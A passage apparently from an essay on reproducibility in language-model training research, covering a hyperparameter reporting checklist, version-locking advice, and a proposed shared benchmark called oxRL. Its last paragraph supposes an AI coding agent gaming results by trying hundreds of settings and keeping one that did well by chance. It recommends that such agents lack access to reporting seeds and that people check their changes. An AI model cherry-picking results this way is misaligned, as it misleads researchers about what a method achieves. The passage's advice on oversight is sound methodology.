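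Eimer and colleagues provide a publication checklist that covers the search space, tuning method, budget, tuning seeds, test seeds and final hyperparameters. The ICLR Blog Track guide also recommends listing every implementation detail, locking the versions of all software and keeping the program in a single file, so that a file comparison shows exactly what changed. According to the guide, projects without locked versions failed to run about 80% of the time.

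Li proposes oxRL as a shared benchmark for language model training methods. Adding a method would require only a new loss function. The benchmark supplies a fixed evaluation protocol with statistical tests, the configuration of each experiment and all the raw outputs, so other researchers could check the analysis without repeating the training. It would be more informative if it also required the same amount of hyperparameter search for each method.

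AI coding agents could do much of the work in this procedure, such as listing choices and moving a detail from one codebase to another. Separate seeds for tuning and reporting matter more when an agent can launch its own experiments, because it can try hundreds of settings and keep one that did well by chance. The agent should therefore have no access to the reporting seeds and test prompts. A person should also check each change the agent makes to match a published curve, because two errors that cancel out can produce the right curve.
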